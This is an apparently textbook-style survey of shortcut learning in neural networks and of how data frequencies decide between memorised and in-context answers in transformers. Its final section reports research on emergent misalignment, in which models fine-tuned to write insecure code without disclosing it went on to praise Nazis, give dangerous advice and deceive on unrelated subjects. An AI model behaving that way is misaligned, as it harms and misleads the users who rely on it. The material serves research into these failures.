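### Simple features and lost training signal

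In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that training favors simple features. They call a feature simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes using it. One piece is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, but the boundary needs four pieces if the classes alternate in five slabs along a line.

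Their main datasets had 50 features, each of which could predict the label perfectly on its own. One needed a single cut, and the other 49 were slabs. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 slabs made no difference. Networks also relied entirely on the simple feature when it could give at most 95% accuracy and the slabs could still give 100%, so in that case the preference lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data.

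Nagarajan and colleagues point out that models rely on shortcuts even when the core feature is just as simple, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the harder features later. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes that the feature learned fastest uses up the training signal. An example changes the weights only to the extent that the model still assigns probability to the wrong answer. In the hand-worked model, the two features agree on 95% of the examples. After 50 steps, each of these examples has less than a tenth of its original effect on the weights, so most of the data adds almost nothing more to what the model learns about either feature.

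The name comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it for the way frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Under the 2020 paper's more general definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in very wide networks with two coupled features of unequal strength.

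Its simplest demonstration uses two classes of points that curve around each other. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the researchers shifted the points slightly to leave a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network ignored the vertical axis almost completely. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual methods against overfitting didn't restore the curved boundary. But starvation can also reduce overfitting, because the model ignores weaker features, and this helps if the dominant feature also works where people use the model.

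### Large margins

Another explanation concerns where training ends up if it runs long enough. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss slowly approaches the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this solution can favour a shortcut over a core feature that predicts the label perfectly.

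They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples. The core feature had size 1 and was always right, while the shortcut had size 10 and was right 90% of the time. The main difference from the hand-worked model was another 298 inputs of pure noise. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

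The model can also use the noise to fit the exceptions. Each exception has its own random pattern, so the model can add up these patterns and put a little weight on the total. This raises the exceptions' margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs, $d$, but disturbs the other examples only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. If the exceptions are few enough, a shortcut plus memorised noise needs smaller weights than a rule based mostly on the core feature. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so memorising exceptions doesn't require an enormous network. The linear models of Hermann and colleagues couldn't memorise noise because their inputs contained only the two features, which probably explains why those models showed so little bias.

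This also happens with real images, without added noise. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to fit images using only core features grow with the number of images, presumably because larger collections contain harder examples. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit everything. When the shortcut has size 1, its weight in the max-margin solution is at least $1 - 2\sqrt{r}$. If $r$ is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.2. That is enough to turn a typical correct answer, with a margin of 1, into a wrong one.

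They also separated this effect from the slow decline in shortcut reliance seen in the hand-worked model. Starting from a balanced image set, they duplicated the examples that agreed with the shortcut until these outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Duplicates don't change the max-margin solution, but the networks still relied more on the shortcut, so both effects matter in practice.

Puli and colleagues concluded that training should aim for equal margins, and they proved that an equal-margin model in their linear task uses only the core feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that shortcuts can dominate even when training controls the margins. They used the neural tangent kernel, a method that treats training as learning many separate components. Each component has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, and under a squared-error loss its remaining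 error shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is training time. In their linear model the data form clusters, and components along larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the model learns the majority pattern first.

It also keeps relying on that pattern. If the cluster centres have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

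$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\sigma^2$ is the spread within clusters. Take a common cluster with 47.5% of the data and a rare one with 2.5%. With a spread of 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. With a spread of 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.71, and with no spread they are equal. The formula describes a model trained on squared error. But a stronger and stronger penalty on large margins makes a model trained on the logistic loss approach the same solution, so the penalty doesn't remove the preference.

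The two results probably differ because of this spread. In the task Puli and colleagues used, the core feature has the same value in every example of a class, so equal margins are possible. Real waterbirds vary, so the assumptions of Lim and colleagues are more realistic in this respect. However, their proof covers only linear models and a limit that nobody would use in practice. Puli and colleagues still reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks by controlling margins, so the search for large margins seems to be one of several causes of shortcut learning.

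### A proof for the XOR problem

Most of this theory concerns linear models, or networks wide enough to behave like them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a nonlinear two-layer network trained with standard stochastic gradient descent. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different (the XOR problem), so neither predicts the label alone. The third number agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

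Training goes through three phases. In the first, which is very short, the units adjust until each one's weight on the shortcut has the same sign as its effect on the answer. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The core weights also grow, but they start far behind. In the last and longest phase, the network is already confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, so the push towards the core feature becomes exponentially small. As $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough, up to small factors, to learn the XOR rule.

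The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified calculation, but both are more encouraging. In the simplified version the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. For 5% exceptions that is 2.94, the same level the shortcut in the hand-worked model would reach by itself. The core feature then grows exponentially at the rate

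$$R = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

until it overtakes. The table applies this to a core weight that starts at 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Exceptions | Growth rate of the core feature | Time until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

The model relies on the shortcut first because it is easier to extract than the core feature. The share of training examples in which the shortcut fails determines how long this reliance lasts. If training stops during that period, the model will use the shortcut, even if the network could have learned the core feature.

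### Judging ease in advance

Once someone has named a suspected feature, its reliability is easy to count. How easily a network learns the feature is harder to measure, because that depends on the network as well as the data. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, Murali, Puli and colleagues call a misleading feature a "shortcut" only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, since a harder one does little damage. In their medical and general image datasets, potential shortcuts were the features that a network's first layers picked up early in training, and accuracy curves alone did not reveal them.

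Lim and colleagues propose directly measuring how easy a set of labels is to learn by how closely it lines up with the components that a network learns fastest. In pictures of digits with a patch in one corner, the measure rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels across. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, the shortcut scored higher than the true label. The researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's answers on the test set, so the measure didn't predict the shortcut. They also report that the measure can miss a shortcut.

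A version of the same idea that takes little compute is to relabel the training images by the suspected feature and briefly train the same network on those labels. If it learns to tell land from water much faster than it learns to tell the birds apart, and few pictures break the usual pairing of bird and background, a network trained on the original labels is likely to rely on the background.

### Which layers change

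A network processes an image in layers, and a shortcut might affect only some of them. To find out, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some layers on skewed images and the rest on clean versions of the same images. Suppose a network has an early part and a late part, and let $E(\text{early}, \text{late})$ be its error on clean test images, with S for a part trained on skewed data and C for a part trained on clean data. The error that the skew adds is $E(S,S) - E(C,C)$, and it splits in two ways:

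$$E(S,S) - E(C,C) = \underbrace{E(S,S) - E(C,S)}_{\text{encoding by the early part}} + \underbrace{E(C,S) - E(C,C)}_{\text{underuse by the late part}}$$

$$E(S,S) - E(C,C) = \underbrace{E(S,S) - E(S,C)}_{\text{amplification by the late part}} + \underbrace{E(S,C) - E(C,C)}_{\text{forgetting by the early part}}$$

Encoding is the error that would disappear if the early layers had been trained on clean data. It measures how much the early layers help the later layers use the shortcut. Forgetting is the error that remains even when the later layers are trained on clean data. It measures how much useful information about the core feature the early layers have lost.

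The comparison is fair only if the training data is the only difference between the layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore trained the networks side by side from the same starting weights and with the same sequence of images, but added the skew for only one. The networks shared some blocks of layers, and the remaining blocks adapted to the shared blocks during training.

They tested four types of image network, each divided into six blocks, on Waterbirds, CelebA, and a version of CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects and animals) in which a faint digit in a corner indicated the class. With the stronger skew, 127 of every 128 images followed the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this raised the clean-test error of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 2.1% to 18.2%.

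In the watermarked pictures, the block with the largest share of encoding accounted for 76% in one network and between 49% and 66% in the other three, so no single block was fully responsible. The blocks' separate shares also didn't sum to 100%. In a small vision transformer, the six blocks' shares came to about 151% for encoding and about 3% for forgetting. The encoding total is probably high because the shortcut has to pass through several blocks, so cleaning any one of them interrupts it. The forgetting total is probably low because clean blocks can compensate for a single skewed one, so the network loses the core feature only when several blocks are skewed together.

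The researchers therefore also switched the blocks one after another, starting from the input. For encoding, they started with a fully skewed network and recorded how much of the added error disappeared as each block was switched to clean data. For forgetting, they started with a fully clean network and recorded how much of that error appeared as each block was switched to skewed data. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on Waterbirds.

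| Block | Added encoding | Added forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 35.4% | 28.6% |
| 6 (final layer) | 0.4% | 67.0% |

Encoding built up gradually through the first five blocks, and forgetting happened almost entirely in the last two. Encoding and forgetting followed the same general order in the other networks and datasets, but the details differed. Networks encoded the watermark in earlier blocks than the correlation between gender and hair colour in CelebA, which makes sense because gender is a more abstract feature than a digit in a corner. A repair aimed at one fixed set of layers is therefore unlikely to work for every network and dataset.

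### Whether the core feature survives

The last column of the table shows that the first five blocks account for about 33% of the added error, the share that remains when those blocks have seen only skewed data and the final layer has seen only clean data. A clean final layer would therefore reduce the error from 18.2% to about 7.5%, still well above the 2.1% of a fully clean network. This result is evidence against an assumption many researchers have made, that a network trained on skewed data still learns the core feature and merely gives it too little weight. If that were true, retraining only the final layer should be enough to fix the problem.

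Across all twelve combinations of network and dataset under the stronger skew, a clean final layer removed between 67% and 88% of the added error. The networks had kept most of the useful information about the core feature but lost a substantial part of it. However, they were all pretrained on ImageNet and probably had good features for birds and faces before they were trained on any skewed data. The results may therefore reflect how well fine-tuning preserves old features more than whether skewed data can teach new ones.

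The XOR results suggest that the share of exceptions matters when a network is trained from scratch. When exceptions are extremely rare, the network hardly learns the core feature, so a new final layer would have little of it to use. When exceptions were common enough in the simulations, some units learned the core feature and others kept the shortcut. These units formed two nearly separate parts of the network, and reweighting the final layer should work best in that case.

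*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) looked for such a separation in real image networks by scoring how much each unit depends on a misleading feature. The separation was only partial, and varied in degree between types of network. The paper concludes that the assumptions behind existing repairs are incomplete. On present evidence, "learned but underused" describes many pretrained networks well, but it is risky to assume this of a network trained from scratch on data with very few exceptions.

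### Hospital markers and camera traces

The pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals is an early real case, which John Zech and colleagues reported in *PLoS Medicine* in 2018. Unlike a bird's appearance in Waterbirds, which settles the label, a chest X-ray often leaves doubt, so the hospital's pneumonia rate adds information that the lungs don't provide. Puli and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of problem, because even the best possible classifier for the training data would use the shortcut.

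Suppose one hospital contributes 1,000 scans with 300 cases of pneumonia, and another contributes 1,000 scans with 20 cases. A model that recognises only the hospital marker would have an AUC of 0.76 on the pooled scans, even though it can't distinguish between patients at the same hospital. A metal token is also probably much easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung, because it is bright and has a fixed shape. The token covers few pixels, so size isn't the only thing that makes a feature easy to detect.

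*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint patterns that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. Unlike a metal token, these patterns are normally invisible to people. They correlate with subject matter because people photograph different things in different ways. In a web collection of captioned pictures, for example, images of football were taken at longer focal lengths than images of plots of land.

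To test whether such correlations cause networks to use the traces, the researchers recompressed the ImageNet pictures with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and varied how often a picture received its class's setting instead of a random one. As the correlation grew stronger, the networks encoded more information about compression and relied on it more. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training set. A developer who tested only on pictures compressed by that rule would have seen an improvement.

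In addition to JPEG settings, networks trained with the artificial correlation became better at identifying how someone had resized a picture and which company had made the camera, though neither was part of the manipulation. They seem to have become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.

Naturally occurring correlations between camera settings and subject had a similar effect. The researchers trained separate networks on three samples of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which these correlations were strong, ordinary or weak. They then had the networks find a picture of the same subject taken with a different kind of camera. Networks trained on the strongly correlated sample were the most affected by the camera in this search and the worst at recognising what was in a picture.

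Sensitivity to these traces helps to distinguish generated images from photographs. Stojnić and colleagues think this partly explains why some general-purpose image networks are so good at detecting generated images. A trace that is a shortcut for recognising a bird can therefore be a core feature for deciding whether the photograph is real.

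## How uneven frequencies decide whether a model uses memory or context

Sometimes two methods agree on every training example, unlike a shortcut and a core feature, which disagree on at least a few. In that case, the frequencies in the data can decide which of the two methods a model learns. The best-studied example is in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which can often answer a question either from memory or from the prompt.

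Suppose a prompt shows one handwritten character labelled 24 and another labelled 7, then asks for the label of a new drawing of the first character. If that character was always labelled 24 in training, a model can recall the label from associations stored in its weights during training, which is called in-weights learning. The model can also find the matching drawing in the prompt and copy its label. This is in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Both methods give 24. Swapping the two labels in the prompt shows which method the model uses, because it will answer 7 if it copies and still answer 24 if it recalls.

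### Training on sequences of characters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on prompts of this kind. They used 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character normally kept one label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels.

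The model could copy the right label only if the ninth character was also among the first eight. In "bursty" sequences, it appeared there three times. Another character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by giving the most common label. The researchers drew the characters in the remaining sequences at random. The share of bursty sequences therefore determined how strongly characters clustered, similar to how a rare surname tends to recur within one news article.

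After training, the researchers tested the two methods separately:

- **In-context learning:** The prompt showed four drawings each of two characters that the model had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. The researchers compared the model's scores for those two labels only, so guessing would be right half the time.
- **In-weights learning:** The prompt used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character was not among the first eight. Guessing would usually be right once in 1,600 attempts.

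Raising either the share of bursty sequences or the number of characters led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the drawings. Models needed both bursty sequences and many characters to learn in context.

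Anything that made memorising harder had a similar effect. Models relied more on the prompt when a character had several possible labels, only one of which was used in each sequence, or when drawings of the same character varied more. Architecture also mattered, since older recurrent networks of similar size never learned in context from the same data.

### Why a moderate skew supports both methods

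In these experiments every character was equally common, and no model did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then drew the 12,800 characters from power laws with different exponents. With an exponent of 0, the models learned in context but memorised nothing. With an exponent of 1, they learned in context and also memorised the ten most common characters. With larger exponents, they did not learn in context. At 3, they memorised even the ten most common characters less well, because three characters made up 97% of the data. The models did not memorise the rare characters at any exponent.

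A rough calculation helps explain this. Suppose recall becomes more reliable than copying once a character has appeared 1,000 times in a model's training data (an arbitrary threshold). The table shows how often copying would still be more reliable.

| Exponent | Characters met 1,000 times after 1 million sequences | Share of sequences about other characters | Same share after 12.8 million sequences |
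|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 99 | 48% | 23% |
| 2 | 24 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

With an even distribution, no character is common enough to memorise early on, so all the training favours copying. With an exponent of 2, a few characters account for nearly everything, and there is little left to gain from copying. An exponent of 1 provides common characters to memorise and also a large supply of rare ones that the model can only label by copying. (Power laws can also speed up learning, as a later section explains.)

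Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training set-up. Their models trained with an exponent of 1 learned both methods but did not reliably learn when to use each. They did well when they had to choose between the two labels shown in the prompt, but when they could give any label, they often gave one that was not in the prompt.

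### How a transformer copies and recalls

Copying depends on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier positions in the prompt to the current one. A head in an early layer copies information about each drawing to the position of the label after it. A head in a later layer then finds the label whose drawing matches the new one and copies that label to the output. The later head is called an induction head, though the name is also used for the whole mechanism. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the mechanism as emerging abruptly during training.

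A model can recall a drawing's label without a matching example in the context, because its weights connect the drawing's features directly to the label. Training has to build that connection separately for each character. Copying a label from the context is one general procedure, so training on any character can improve it for all of them. This is why models tend to learn copying when items are rare but clustered.

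### In-context learning can fade

The table also implies that copying will lose its advantage if training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran the same kind of experiment for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as before. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared, even though every training sequence was bursty and copying would always have worked. Meanwhile, in-weights learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the change wasn't visible in the loss.

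Deeper networks did not stop in-context learning from fading. More characters slowed the decline, and an exponent of 1 delayed both the appearance of in-context learning and its decline. With an exponent of 2, it never appeared. A penalty on large weights preserved in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained, but the models then memorised little or nothing. The only way they found to keep both methods was to stop training at the right time, so the coexistence seen at an exponent of 1 may be temporary.

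Memorising and copying from context seem to compete for space inside the network. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, yet when the researchers trained on data that allowed only one method, extra width consistently helped only memorising. Wider networks therefore probably keep in-context learning for longer because memorising interferes less with copying.

In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduced the appearance and fading of in-context learning in a simplified model, in which a gate selects between an in-weight predictor and an in-context predictor. They also produced similar behaviour in a large language model by fine-tuning it on different collections of prompts.

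In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer network came to rely on both memory and context. Each prompt had two labelled drawings, one of which showed the same character as the query. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network first gave the label copied from the prompt and, after much more training, the one it remembered. But it still needed the correct label to be somewhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong drawing, and scored barely above chance without it.

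The second-layer heads hardly changed during this switch and kept copying a label from the prompt. The first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous position, which links each label to its drawing, and began attending to the current position. After that, stored associations determined which label the second layer copied.

Because the methods share this second layer, learning one also helps a network learn the other. A network trained on a task that only copying could solve learned very slowly, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had already switched to stored associations.

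The model may eventually rely on memory because an item's label is always the same, while the drawing in the prompt differs from the one in the query. To test this, researchers made the two drawings identical, and in-context learning no longer faded, including in a 12-layer network. Whether in-context learning lasts therefore depends on both how often each item appears and how closely the examples in the prompt match the query.

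### Circuits that form in stages

Copying can't explain how a model answers when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied this with three tasks that assigned different labels to the same 64 items. The network saw four labelled examples from one task and had to work out which task they came from in order to label a new item.

A network with one attention head per layer learned to use the examples in its prompt in three stages. It first ignored them and used memorised pairs of items and labels, with 30–40% accuracy. It then used the labels in the prompt without linking them to their items, and reached about 75%. Finally, it linked each item to its label and reached 100%.

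The middle stage works by elimination. Take two tasks and $K$ items, each with its own label. The query has one possible label under each task, and if one of these already belongs to another item in the prompt, it must be wrong. With four examples this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess, so its expected accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32. Trained networks restricted to this method matched the formula almost exactly.

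When some items were more common than others, networks tended to skip the early stages, which rely on memorised pairs. When one task was more common, networks memorised that task first and went straight to making full use of examples for the other tasks. The effect of an exponent therefore depends on whether it skews the items or the tasks.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly even though the internal changes were still abrupt. A smooth training curve is therefore weak evidence that a model used the same method throughout training.

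### Remembering an ordering or working it out

Russin, Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to reasoning in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (November 2026). If Leo is taller than Max and Max is taller than Owen, Leo must be taller than Owen. A person or network can reach this conclusion by comparing ranks it has already learned or by combining the stated relations one step at a time.

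These methods produce opposite patterns of error. When two items are farther apart in the ordering, they are easier to compare from memory but harder to compare step by step, because more steps are needed. Forty people who had learned one ordering of seven pictures showed the first pattern on those pictures and the second on new ones. So did small transformers and 15 of 18 large language models, tested on familiar facts such as country populations and on invented orderings.

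The researchers then varied the skew, but only in small transformers, because a person's upbringing and a large language model's pretraining are difficult to control. Each network trained on 100 orderings of the same items, with a cue for which ordering applied. The frequencies followed a power law with one of 14 exponents from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained ten networks at each exponent. As the exponent rose, networks became better at recalling trained orderings and worse at working out new ones from the prompt. Networks trained with exponents between 2 and 4 were good at both.

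That range is well above the exponent of 1 that worked for characters, so no single exponent is best for every task. With 100 orderings, the most common one makes up 61% of training at an exponent of 2 and 92% at 4. The remaining 8% was enough to teach the step-by-step method. Russin and colleagues explain the choice between memory and context by how much work each requires. Storing an ordering takes training but makes later answers quick, so it is worthwhile only if the same ordering keeps coming up. Working it out takes extra steps every time but can handle any ordering. Conflict between orderings also matters. Networks fine-tuned on several orderings remembered them less well when the orderings rearranged the same items than when each had its own items.

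Interventions on the networks confirmed that recall and step-by-step reasoning use different parts. Erasing the activation direction that encoded rank reduced recall but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling two attention heads that read the prompt instead reduced reasoning and left recall largely intact. The same contrast appeared in Qwen3-32B, a large language model.

Training only partly determines whether a model uses memory or context. When the prompt reversed a familiar ordering, models tended to follow memory if they answered immediately, but reasoning first made them more likely to follow the prompt. Allowing language models to reason more improved accuracy on reversed orderings in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject.

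### From small tasks to language models

None of these experiments varied the exponent in the pretraining text of a large language model. The closest evidence on word frequencies comes from *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), for which Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small language models on real and artificial text. They varied how often words recurred and how often a recurring word was followed by the same word as before. Induction heads never formed when the same word followed only 10% of the time, however often words recurred. They did form when it followed at least 30% of the time, even if only a tenth of the words were repeats.

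The overall shape of the word distribution mattered only near this threshold, where a power law could change the outcome. For ordinary text, repeated word pairs may therefore matter more than the exponent. Results from small tasks can also reverse on real text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found that longer prompts delayed induction heads in an artificial task, but Aoyama and colleagues found that they appeared after fewer training updates with longer text sequences. Longer stretches of real text contain more repeats, and each update covers more words.

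Developers can change clustering without changing the documents in a dataset. They usually join several documents into one fixed-length training sequence, so the model can use all the earlier text in the sequence, including unrelated documents, to predict each word. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same documents, arranged in different ways. They measured accuracy on seven classification tasks with 20 examples in the prompt. They measured clustering by the power-law exponent of word frequencies within a sequence, where a lower value means more clustering.

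| How documents share a sequence | Exponent within sequences | Accuracy from examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 2.122 | 63.5% |
| Random documents from one source | 2.119 | 65.0% |
| Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9% |
| Each word draws only on its own document | 2.119 | 70.5% |

The first three rows seem to confirm that clustering improves in-context learning. But the last arrangement did about as well as similar documents, even though it had no more clustering than the second. The benefit may therefore come from removing distracting text. With sequences four times as long, keeping documents separate gave the best result, 71.2%.

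It is also unclear how far fading applies to language models. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found it in BERT-style models, which are trained to fill in missing words in natural text. On a test of identifying parts of speech, the models' ability to use context for entirely new words soon fell to chance, while a less demanding form of this ability faded much more slowly. Singh, Chan and colleagues suggested that the large vocabulary and power-law frequencies of language might delay fading in large language models, but they did not test any such models.

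Small changes to pretraining text can alter how a language model uses its prompt. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, tended to copy a word form from the prompt when it should have combined the parts shown there into a new one. Replacing 3% of its continued pretraining text with artificial documents containing such combinations cut the probability of copying from 0.82 to near zero within 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Continued training on ordinary text did not stop the copying. Copying and combining both rely on the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether an equally small change could move a model from memory to context.

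## How a narrow fine-tuning set changes answers on unrelated subjects

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow subject can change its answers on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mention. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant wrote code with a security hole without saying so. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and stated falsehoods in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

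The researchers tested the model on open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on a longer list of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, but had fixed the 48 in advance. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate.

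Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. In the other control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes this as the control that defines the effect, because the misalignment largely disappears even though the code is the same. The user's stated reason changes what the answer implies about the assistant's intentions.

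However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version used as a control did give misaligned answers when the test prompt also mentioned an educational purpose.

Harmless training data can cause a similar change. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also adopted a 19th-century persona on other subjects, and that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Emergent misalignment is therefore probably one case of a more general effect of fine-tuning.

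### Which models it affects

Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little, so Schreiber and Goldstein compared a model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open-weight models, only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. Across all 13 models, the effect grew with model size (correlation 0.67).

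The subject of the training data also affects the result. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned. This is weaker evidence that misalignment spreads to unrelated subjects, because many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which are close to reckless medical advice.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on questions outside the training subject. They scored each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

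$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A model whose rate of deceptive answers rises from 60% to 77% scores 0.425. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the effect could still be stronger above 200 billion. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions, but discrimination still rose by 0.18 on the same scale, so a rate of zero on those questions is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

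The two newest models had the lowest scores, but that is not enough evidence to conclude that newer models are immune. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only a quarter of the layers, which may explain its low score. How hard researchers train a model also matters. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that misalignment usually grew as training loss fell. Different training settings may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

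### The persona explanation

The leading explanation starts with pretraining. A model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and it can predict the next word better if its activations reflect what kind of person is speaking. Researchers have found directions in activation space, which are fixed patterns of change across the activations, that correspond to kinds of speakers. Moving further along one of these directions makes that kind of speaker's words more likely. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default.

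Fine-tuning on insecure code has to make 6,000 bad answers more likely. The model already has a direction for a careless or malicious speaker, and strengthening it makes all 6,000 more likely at once. This is easier than learning something specific to programming, much as a large background is easier for an image classifier to use than a small bird. Because the same direction influences answers on every subject, strengthening it also changes answers that have nothing to do with code.

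A calculation with invented numbers shows why the assistant's apparent intentions matter. Suppose the odds that the speaker is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious speaker is ten times as likely as a careful one to write insecure code unasked. After $n$ examples,

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 10^{\,n}$$

so the odds are even after four examples and 100 to 1 after six. If the user has asked for insecure code for a course, a careful teacher would write it too. The factor is then close to 1, and the odds hardly move. Old bird names shift the odds towards a 19th-century speaker in the same way. Gradient descent does not carry out this calculation, and fine-tuning uses far more than six examples, but the two controls and the bird names all fit it.

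Nadaf calls this the inference account. Under the alternative, the accumulation account, the effects are broad because some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour too. To separate the two accounts, Nadaf looked for persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. Nadaf did this for four subjects and kept four directions for each. The sets overlapped by 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random directions.

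Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

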